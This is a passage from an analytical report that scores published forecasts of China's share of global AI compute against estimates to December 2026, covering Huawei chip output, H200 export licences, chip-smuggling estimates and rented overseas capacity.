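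ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e and reaches 2.8 million by assuming a low utilisation rate of 20% across the whole fleet. The 20% figure is based partly on conversations. A rate of 40% would give 1.4 million, so the agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates depends on this assumption.

Idle chips don't explain why an official share would be higher than Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI also counts chips whether or not they are in use. They would affect a comparison of compute in use only if Chinese chips were idle more often than chips elsewhere.

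### IDC's forecasts

The most widely quoted forecasts in exaflops come from IDC, a US market research company that publishes them with the Chinese server maker Inspur. Early in 2025, IDC (2025) forecast 1,037 exaflops of intelligent computing in China for that year and 2,782 for 2028. This was already an upward revision from the previous edition, which forecast 1,117 exaflops for 2027 and annual growth of 33.9% instead of 46.2%.

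Both editions' forecasts were far too low when judged against the official totals. The NDA's figure for the end of 2025 was 53% above IDC's forecast of 1,037 exaflops, which the official total had probably passed by September. A year later, the total was 2,592 exaflops, or 93% of IDC's forecast for 2028.

The definitions seem close enough for a rough comparison. IDC's estimate of 725 exaflops for 2024, reported in 环球网's Chinese news article *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*, fits well with the official figure of 788 six months later. But if the agencies doubled their total in late 2025 partly by counting older chips they had previously missed, some of IDC's error comes from that change in coverage, which a forecast of chip purchases couldn't have anticipated. IDC did underestimate growth, but probably by less than 53%.

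In another report in September 2026, IDC and Inspur attributed the latest surge in demand to AI agents, which multiply the number of tokens that models process, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026).

### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026, some experts suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than its public reports indicate. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reported that MIIT's official figure of 1,882 exaflops was more than 6,000 times higher than the figure for Chinese machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

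Differences in numerical precision explain part of this gap. The Top500 ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform much more slowly than lower-precision arithmetic. The Star acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 by the Top500's standard. That would reduce the ratio from 6,000 to roughly 400–700.

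Most of the remaining gap arises because owners choose whether to submit their machines to the Top500 list, and few companies submit their commercial AI data centres. The same comparison would make American companies look secretive too. Google's 5 million H100e equal about 4,900 exaflops at 16 bits, or 2,700 times the Top500 speed of El Capitan, the fastest US supercomputer on the list.

The claim has some basis. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines and probably had more of the world's fastest supercomputers than the list showed.

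But the conversion doesn't support a hidden stock anywhere near the size of the headline figure. At 16-bit precision, 1,882 exaflops equal 1.9 million H100e, only slightly more than the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk had already estimated to be in China.

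## Did China's share of AI compute change as forecast?

China's share of owned compute fell further than forecasters expected, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its share of accessed compute was about 14%, close to the main forecast. Most of the forecasts run to the end of 2027, so these results are provisional.

### Expectations before 2025

Few of the analysts who assessed the October 2022 export rules gave numerical forecasts. That month, Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the United States was trying to cut China off from advanced AI chips and from the software and equipment it would need to make its own. He didn't estimate what share of the world's compute China would still have.

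China's share fell, as it would if the rules worked as Allen described. But China still had access to foreign chips. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips totaling 463,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count, mostly A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. Smuggling and offshore rental supplied about three times as much. The forecast was also hard to get wrong because it gave no number, so a drop to 10% would have fitted it as well as a drop to 1%.

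In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China could overtake the United States and might "simply outbuild the US on the largest training clusters". He wrote that China could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia used for the A100. Huawei's 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar, and China could make up that difference by spending more. Electricity would then be the main constraint, because a trillion-dollar cluster might need 100 gigawatts. But in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

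Aschenbrenner's claim is about individual clusters, so China's national share of compute can't confirm or refute it, and nobody has yet built a trillion-dollar cluster. National data are relevant to his premise that chips would not be the main constraint, which so far looks wrong. Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy rates in Chinese data centres, while Tencent couldn't buy enough GPUs in 2025. Aschenbrenner did say, though, that how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce was a critical open question.

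### What a constant share requires

A country's share changes according to a simple rule:

new share = old share × (growth of the country's compute ÷ growth of the world's compute)

If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, China's must also grow 3.3-fold for its share to stay the same. If China only doubles its compute, a 5% share falls to 3% and a 15% share to 9%.

AI compute may now be growing more slowly than its average since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a 2.6-fold increase over the year to late 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and uses growth rates of both 3.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year.

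| World growth in 2026 | World stock, end of 2026 | China's compute for a 5% share | Increase from 2025 | China's compute for a 15% share | Increase from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 66 million | 3.3 million | 2.3 million | 9.9 million | 6.9 million |
| 2.6-fold | 52 million | 2.6 million | 1.6 million | 7.8 million | 4.8 million |

A forecast that China's share of global AI compute will stay constant implies that China's compute will grow very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 530,000 H100e in 2025. China would have to add three to four times that amount in 2026 to keep a 5% share, and 9 to 13 times that amount to keep a 15% share.

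### How the three shares moved

Only the owned share has data for several dates from a single organisation using a single method. Epoch AI's sales database lists Nvidia's models for China (the A800, H800 and H20) separately from Nvidia's other chips. Adding Huawei's chips to these gives a rough series for China.

| Date | China (H100e) | World (H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 155,000 | 1.57 million | 9.8% |
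| September 2024 | 385,000 | 4.98 million | 7.7% |
| End of 2025 | 1.08 million | 20 million | 5.4% |

China's owned compute grew about 7-fold in these two years, but the world's grew almost 13-fold. The Chinese chips in this series made up 11% of all compute sold in 2023, 7% in the first nine months of 2024, and only 3–4% by the third quarter of 2025.

The 2023 share could be wrong by several percentage points. The series omits A100s that Chinese companies bought before the restrictions and Huawei chips from before 2024, and including them would raise China's share. The database also lacks early chips from Google and Amazon, and including those would lower it. The decline is fairly certain, because the world's stock at the end of 2023 would have to have been almost twice the recorded figure for China's share to have been 5.4% then.

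China's share of installed compute probably fell less in proportion, because the stock of smuggled chips grew about as fast as the world's total stock. ChinaTalk's median estimates are that 140,000 H100e of chips were smuggled in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. The 2024 chips were about 2% of the world's stock of 6 to 7 million H100e at the end of that year, and the two years' chips together were about 2% of the stock at the end of 2025. But the 2024 estimate is very uncertain, so smuggling could have grown much faster or slower than the medians imply.

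Smuggling apparently continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would power about a million H100s, even if the figure includes cooling and a data centre's other power needs. This is more than twice ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025, but the world's stock has also more than doubled since then.

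No earlier estimate of accessed compute used ChinaTalk's method, so its 14% can't be compared with a past share. The share may have held steady, because offshore rental gave Chinese companies a way to use chips they couldn't import. It may also have fallen from a higher level that nobody measured.

The published percentages don't all measure the same thing, so joining them into a trend can be misleading. In April 2026, Epoch AI put China's share of owned compute at just over 5%. In October, it reported that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, but that figure is for installed compute and was derived from customs records and domestic production. The two figures therefore don't show that China's share doubled in half a year.

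Comparing the 15% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) with the 10% gives an equally false decline, because the 15% is China's share of a sample of known clusters. Neither pair of figures shows how China's position changed.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, made separate forecasts for the companies that own chips and the companies that use them.

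Dean forecast that the share of AI compute owned by China's "Big Four" (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) would fall from 9% at the end of 2024 to 8% at the end of 2027. The forecast assumed that export controls would make chips slightly harder to obtain, that the United States would continue to enforce those controls poorly, and that Chinese manufacturers would increase production but remain about three years behind Nvidia in quality.

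The starting figure was probably too high. Nine per cent of Dean's world stock of 8.5 million H100e is 765,000 H100e. Epoch AI's database lists only about 480,000 H100e of Huawei chips and Nvidia's China models through the end of 2024, and that total covers all Chinese companies, not just four. Adding the A100s missing from that count would close less than a third of the gap. Dean also meant to count only chips with at least a quarter of an H100's performance, which excludes the H20. Without H20s, the Chinese total would be about 335,000 H100e.

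Dean was right that the owned share would decline but greatly underestimated how far. For the share to recover to 8% by the end of 2027, China's owned compute would now have to grow over 20% faster than the world's in both 2026 and 2027, or about 3.2-fold a year if the world's grew 2.6-fold.

The forecast of accessed compute was more accurate. Dean added the Big Four's chips to half of the chips owned outside China and the United States, because many of the chips in those other countries were in Malaysia and Singapore and were probably serving Chinese users or being smuggled onwards. This gave China a 14% share at the end of 2024, and Dean expected about 13% at the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 is 14%. The absolute amounts are also close, since 13–14% of Dean's forecast world stock for 2025 is about 2.4 million H100e and ChinaTalk's median is 2.8 million.

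Some of this success came from errors that cancelled out. Dean's total included about 9 percentage points from chips that Chinese companies owned and 4 to 5 points from chips they rented or smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates just under 7 points from owned chips and more than 7 from rented and smuggled ones. Dean was right that Chinese companies depended heavily on Southeast Asia, but they depended on it more than the forecast implied. ChinaTalk's range of 9% to 24% is also so wide that many other forecasts would have fallen within it.

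Dean's forecast of the world total for 2025 was close, at 18 million H100e against Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million. His forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 now looks too low, because 2.6-fold growth from 20 million would take the stock to 52 million. AI 2027 was too cautious on this measure, although AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that its quantitative measures overall had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A larger world stock also makes the China forecast harder to meet, because 13% of 52 million is 6.8 million H100e, compared with 5.2 million if the world total were 40 million.

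### "About the same through 2027"

*Why America Wins*, a companion essay from the AI Futures Project, gave slightly different estimates for 2024: the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, with smuggling continuing at a similar level and Chinese manufacturers expanding production.

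The group's reasoning implies that China's share would fall slightly rather than stay constant. The group estimated that compute cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without the controls, and cited reports that they were spending about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025. If US companies didn't pay this premium, Chinese companies would get 1 ÷ (4 × 1.6), or about 16%, as much new compute as US companies. If the rest of the world still got 10%, China would get about 12% of new compute, so its share of the total would drift down from 15% towards 12%.

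The essay doesn't specify whether its forecast covers owned, installed or accessed compute. It includes smuggled chips and doesn't mention rental, so installed compute is the closest match. On that measure, China's share was 9–10% at the end of 2025, well below the forecast 15%. The forecast would look accurate if compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 14% for accessed compute.

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the compute was in the United States, close to the essay's forecast of 75%, and about 10% was in China. That leaves 18% for other countries, compared with the 10% the essay forecast. Chinese companies rent some of the chips in those countries, so the essay may have overstated how much compute was in China but been nearly right about how much Chinese companies could use.

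The group cited the dataset of known clusters as agreeing with its breakdown. This was weak support, since that sample probably overrepresented China.

### Ratios that depended on chip exports

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) offered several scenarios instead of one forecast. It calculated how much more AI compute the United States would acquire than China in 2026 under different export policies. At the time, the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price.

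The scenarios all assume that US companies would produce 6.89 million B300e of chips in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, and that the United States would get three-quarters of the US-designed chips that didn't go to China. With a complete export ban and no smuggling, the United States would therefore acquire 5.17 million B300e, 31 times China's 167,000.

Chips that reach China reduce the US advantage by adding to China's total. If manufacturers can't increase production to replace them, US customers also get fewer chips. IFP calculated the advantage both with and without that increase in production.

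| Scenario for 2026 | US-designed chips reaching China (B300e) | US advantage if production expands | US advantage if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, 4% of planned output smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
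| China buys 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

IFP's B300e is larger than Epoch AI's because IFP credits Blackwell chips for their speed at 4 bits, so one B300 equals about 3.8 H100e instead of 2.5. This favours the United States, whose companies buy most of the Blackwell chips. A comparison at 8 bits would reduce the US advantage by up to a third.

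The scenario closest to 2026 is the ban with smuggling, at 11 or 12 to 1, but it doesn't match exactly because IFP didn't include sales of the H200, which the January 2026 rule made possible. The conditions for the three sales scenarios weren't met, since the H200 has only about half the B30A's arithmetic speed. Smuggling rules out the 31-to-1 scenario.

Second-hand shipment data give a rough idea of how much those sales could have mattered. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an online summary of IDC figures reported by Reuters, puts Nvidia's shipments to China at 678,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. If all of them were H200s and the second half of the year matched the first, China would have received about 360,000 B300e in IFP's units, and the US advantage would be 6.5 to 1 instead of 11 or 12 to 1. That is still far above the 4 to 1 that IFP calculated for the smallest B30A sales.

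The actual number of H200s must be lower, because IDC's count appears to include much weaker cards. IDC says shipments had fallen 44% in a year, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 530,000 H20s in all of 2025. However, IDC's figure of 572,000 Huawei chips in six months suggests that IFP assumed too little Chinese production, which would lower the US advantage.

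IFP's smuggling assumption seems reasonable. IFP calculated that the chips smuggled in 2024 were 4% of US companies' production, and applied the same percentage to 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect server shipments in public trade statistics for 2026. At IFP's price of $530,000 for a server with eight B300s, $11 billion would buy about 166,000 B300s. That is 60% of the 276,000 B300e that IFP assumed, and trade statistics probably miss some of the smuggling.

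Pilz and Khan estimate a US lead over China of about 11 to 1 in installed compute at the end of 2026, almost the same ratio as in the smuggling scenario. But their ratio compares total stocks, whereas the scenario's compares only the chips acquired in 2026. Their estimate also comes from the same organisation as the scenario, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Scores as of December 2026

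| Forecast | Measure | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, October 2022: controls would cut China off | No number | Owned share fell, but China still obtained many chips | Right direction, too vague to score further |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: China could outbuild the US | Largest clusters, no national share | Chips, not buildings, are scarce in China | Too early to score; premise wrong so far |
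| Dean, April 2025: Big Four from 9% to 8% by end of 2027 | Owned | Just over 5% for all Chinese companies at end of 2025 | Too high so far; too early for 2027 |
| Dean, April 2025: 14%, then 13% at end of 2027 | Accessed | About 14% at end of 2025 | On track; too early for 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: about 15% through 2027 | Probably installed | 9–10% at end of 2025 | Too high so far; too early for 2027 |
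| IFP, October 2025: 31 to 1 | Compute acquired in 2026, no smuggling | Smuggling continued | Condition not met |
| IFP, October 2025: 11 or 12 to 1 | Compute acquired in 2026, with smuggling | Probably between 6 and 12 to 1 | Too early to score; plausible |
| IFP, October 2025: from 4 to 1 to a Chinese lead | Compute acquired in 2026, with B30A sales | Rules stopped at the H200 | Condition not met |

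### Export rules and US spending

A fall in China's share doesn't by itself show that export controls worked. US companies were also spending far more on chips, so China's share would have fallen even without controls if its companies hadn't kept up.

In a rough calculation from the AI Futures Project's numbers, lower spending accounts for more of the compute gap between Chinese and US companies than higher prices do. Chinese companies spent a quarter as much as US companies and paid 60% more for each unit of compute, so they got about 16% as much compute. Removing the price difference would raise this to 25%, while matching US spending at the higher price would raise it to 63%.

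The price effect was much larger for some chips than for others. Epoch AI lists an H100 at $25,000 and an H800, which has the same rated speed, at $30,000, only 20% more. An H20 cost $12,000 but provides just 0.15 H100e, or $80,000 per H100e. Chinese companies spent about $18 billion on H20s and got 224,000 H100e. The same money would have bought about 718,000 H100s and raised the share of global AI compute they owned at the end of 2025 from 5.4% to about 8%. The practical loss was smaller because the H20 serves users better than its rated speed suggests.

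Companies that were neither Chinese nor among the five largest US hyperscalers also lost share, though they mostly faced no comparable controls. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers increased their share of the world's compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. China's share fell from about 9% to just over 5%, so everyone else's fell from about 28% to 24%. That is a drop of about a sixth, compared with roughly two-fifths for China.

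If China's share had also fallen by a sixth, it would have been between 7% and 8% at the end of 2025. By this rough measure, the hyperscalers' spending accounts for about 40% of China's decline, and causes specific to China account for the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the other buyers include fast-growing US companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, which may have kept that group's share unusually high.

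According to IFP, Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the H20 in autumn 2025, so some of the lost sales were due to Beijing's decision rather than export controls. The effects of spending and export controls are also hard to separate completely, because the controls can themselves reduce spending. Tencent's capital spending, for example, fell short of its plan because the company couldn't get enough GPUs.

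Dean and the AI Futures Project also assumed in their 2025 forecasts that the United States would keep enforcing its controls poorly through 2027, which may no longer hold. Nanos and colleagues write that since the November 2026 rule on remote access, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If these restrictions last, China's share could fall short of the 13% that Dean forecast for 2027, even though the same forecast fitted the 2025 data well.

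## Where did China's chips come from, compared with what was predicted?

Legal imports supplied far less of China's new compute in 2026 than forecasters expected, while Huawei and smugglers probably supplied more than expected. Chinese companies also rented a lot of compute abroad, which the main forecast for 2026 excluded from its total.

That forecast came from Erich Grunewald, who had co-written the Center for a New American Security's estimate of chip smuggling in 2024. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents (B300e) in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The median equals 800,000 H100e, or about 2.5% of the compute the world will add in 2026 if its stock grows 2.6-fold. He expected legal imports to supply about 60% of China's new chips, with smaller shares from Huawei and smuggling.

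The range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up plausible quantities for each source. An AI chip combines processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the number of chips Huawei can make depends on whichever is scarcer. A Huawei 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies are enough for 750,000 chips, but if Huawei has memory for only 300,000, it can finish only 300,000. Grunewald thought that memory was limiting China's chip output, and he expected output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory company CXMT made more HBM.

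### Legal imports

Sixty per cent of Grunewald's median is 192,000 B300e, or about 480,000 of Nvidia's H200s. US licences would have allowed that many. The Commerce Department approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested by sellers, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. But the records, dated 11 May 2026, mark these sales as "Approved, not shipped".

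Beijing's restrictions were the tighter limit on H200 imports. Chinese customs blocked the chips in January 2026. Two weeks later, the government conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Almost none arrived in the following months. A US official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

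ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told companies to keep the hardware out of mainland China but let them put it in Hong Kong, where engineers on the mainland can use it over a network. Those chips count toward China's owned compute, but they count toward its installed compute only if the analyst includes Hong Kong.

The best evidence for the year's total is Nvidia's revenue. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. At the $25,000 to $30,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for the H100 and H800, this revenue implies 80,000 to 96,000 chips,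 or 32,000 to 38,000 B300e. That is a fifth or less of what Grunewald expected. This estimate excludes AMD's deliveries, for which no figure is public.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives a much larger figure, about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November, but cites no source for it. The figure is probably too high. At $25,000 each, the chips would have cost $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's reported sales, and IFP had estimated that 250,000 H200s were made for China.

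Nvidia's actual H200 sales to China were about 3% of the number modelled by McGuire, an opponent of the sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after the policy change of December 2025, he modelled exports of 3 million H200s in 2026. He calculated that they would give China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

Kessler's testimony also means that few of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in the first half of 2026 can have been legally exported H200s. Adding 96,000 H200s to IFP's scenario of a ban with smuggling reduces the US advantage in newly acquired compute only from 11.7:1 to about 11:1.

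### Huawei's output

McGuire made two forecasts of Huawei's production. His median case used 400,000 chips for 2025, the high end of public estimates, and assumed 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His high case doubled each number.

Compute grows more slowly than the number of chips in both cases, because the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned to introduce in 2026, does fewer calculations per second than the 910C. At 8-bit precision, a 910C equals about 0.78 H100e and a 950 about 0.5. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of the two chips in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. The table converts his forecasts on that basis.

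| Chinese output (H100e) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 310,000 | 640,000 | 1.0 million |
| McGuire, high case | 620,000 | 1.28 million | 2.0 million |
| IFP, all Chinese companies | – | 635,000 | – |
| Later estimates for Huawei | 530,000 | 730,000 | – |

IFP's figure of 167,000 B300e for 2026 is converted to 635,000 H100e, using IFP's count of 3.8 H100e per B300. The later estimate for 2025 is from Epoch AI. The later estimate for 2026, 730,000, assumes that Huawei kept up its pace from the first half of the year and that half of its chips were 950s. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in that first half. If its count includes weaker cards, the 730,000 estimate is too high.

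Most forecasters underestimated Huawei in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 70% above McGuire's median case, which was already high for the time. McGuire cites a US government figure of 200,000 chips for that year and a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now estimates 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 older 910Bs.

SemiAnalysis's estimate was low because the firm thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States had put under export control in December 2024. Dies were plentiful partly because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had illicitly made nearly 3 million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

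China's own factories could also make more dies than Huawei needed. In SemiAnalysis's baseline, Huawei's AI chips require at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. By a conservative estimate, SMIC's advanced production lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

If Epoch AI's numbers are right, Huawei must have had much more memory than SemiAnalysis assumed. But Epoch AI warns against taking these round numbers literally, so the forecasts may have been less wrong than they look.

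For 2026, the median forecasts look roughly right. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia during the year. McGuire had forecast just under 3% in his median case and 4% in his high case. McGuire expects the percentage to fall to about 1% by 2027, and Epoch AI expects it to reach that level by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory. Huawei can therefore produce more compute than expected while China still falls further behind.

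Grunewald's forecast looks too low on Huawei's chips. It left 128,000 B300e for Huawei and smuggling combined, but Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Huawei alone is 212,000. The gap is smaller if Grunewald counted Huawei's chips at less than their rated speed.

### Smuggling

Forecasters expected smuggling to grow, but some still thought it was small after it had become important. In July 2025, Epoch AI wrote that smugglers had probably brought tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A month earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had given a median estimate of about 140,000 for that year. By that estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

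Epoch AI later adopted a figure closer to CNAS's. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e, estimates that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The later chips were also faster, so the compute tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimated the two-year total in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and news investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Most of these come from two cases, one involving Supermicro employees (about 141,000 H100e) and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000).

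Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed investigators had found about a quarter of all diverted compute, though the true fraction could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The second method starts with sellers inside China, where trade in these chips is legal. Journalists had found 70 to 100 vendors. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by a plausible volume for each, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own shipments. This gave 700,000 H100e. The combined median lies between the two methods' results.

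The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because it lacked direct evidence about chips. Known cases would make up most of the smuggling at a detection rate of 80%, but only a small part of it at 10%.

The agreement between Epoch AI, CNAS and ChinaTalk is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendor numbers and volumes largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

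In a separate check using trade statistics, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian and US authorities but not from Chinese customs.

The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. It would buy fewer at the black-market price, which can be up to twice as high.

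These records can't show which chips the servers contained, or whether any were AI chips. Countries' trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording goods that pass through a third country. And the comparison covers only one route, so it can't give a national total.

Purchase records identify actual users but cover very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These records prove that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they are almost no help in estimating how many.

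The best available figure for 2026 is the roughly 166,000 B300s implied by the suspect shipments that Nanos and colleagues found, though some of those servers may not have reached China.

### Grunewald's forecast against the outcome

| New chips in 2026 (B300e) | Forecast | Rough outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 192,000 | 32,000–38,000 |
| Huawei | 128,000, together with smuggling | 255,000–295,000 |
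| Smuggling | (included above) | 166,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 450,000–500,000 |

The range for Huawei runs from McGuire's median case to the pace implied by IDC's count. The total is about 50% above Grunewald's median but well inside his 90% range. He overestimated legal imports about fivefold, but the other two sources together exceeded his forecast by more than legal imports fell short.

The Chinese-owned share of the world's compute still seems to have fallen. Legal imports and Huawei's chips together would bring the Chinese-owned total to about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2026. If the world's stock has reached 52 million H100e, China's share is between 3.5% and 4%, down from 5.4% a year earlier.

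### Chips rented abroad

Grunewald didn't count rented chips as acquired, but he thought the biggest cluster shared by Oracle and ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach about 250,000 B300e. That would be more than three-quarters of the compute he expected all of China to acquire in 2026.

Chinese companies turned to renting chips partly because of the export controls. TechSpot reported that they moved steadily to foreign data centres after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Renting also gave them access to better chips than they could legally buy. ByteDance arranged to use Nvidia's B200s through a Malaysian cloud company, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*.

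The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 37,000 H100e, or roughly 40% as much compute as all the licensed Hopper chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

Nobody has a reliable total, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Removing the chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million, and removing those that leading US laboratories use left about 11 million. King then examined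 Nvidia's smaller customers more closely and reduced the figure to about 9 million.

The upper bound of 9 million H100e is all the capacity that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, including everything that cloud companies rent to other customers. If they rented that much, Chinese companies would be using 45% of the world's AI compute through rental alone. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, and ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million H100e is also much closer to the lower bound than the upper.

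Rental probably grew in 2026. Pilz and Khan put the ratio of US to Chinese compute at 11 to 1 for installed compute and 8 to 1 for accessed compute. If the United States has three-quarters of a world stock of 52 million H100e, these ratios imply that China accesses about 1.3 million H100e (530,000 B300e) more than it has installed. This is more than China appears to have acquired during 2026 from legal imports, Huawei and smuggling combined.

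The November 2026 licence rule now threatens this source. BIS issued it on 16 November, a day before Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped H200 shipments, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Tencent's Japanese deal was more than 40 times the rule's threshold of about 760 H100e, so new deals like it would need a licence.

The rule regulates exporters, so it most directly affects chips that Nvidia and its partners have yet to ship. Its effect on existing clusters is harder to predict. Carnegie found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. If data centres can continue to serve those contracts with the chips they already have, Chinese companies would retain access to a stock that slowly becomes outdated. But Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese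 tenants are already trying to sell their chips, which suggests they expect to lose this business sooner.

### How much each source changes the total

Forecasters underestimated rental more than any other source of chips, mainly because they focused on what China could buy or make. McGuire wrote that he knew of no large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Chinese companies that could rent from Oracle had little need to own one. Even Dean, whose forecast allowed for rental, underestimated how much rented and smuggled chips would add.

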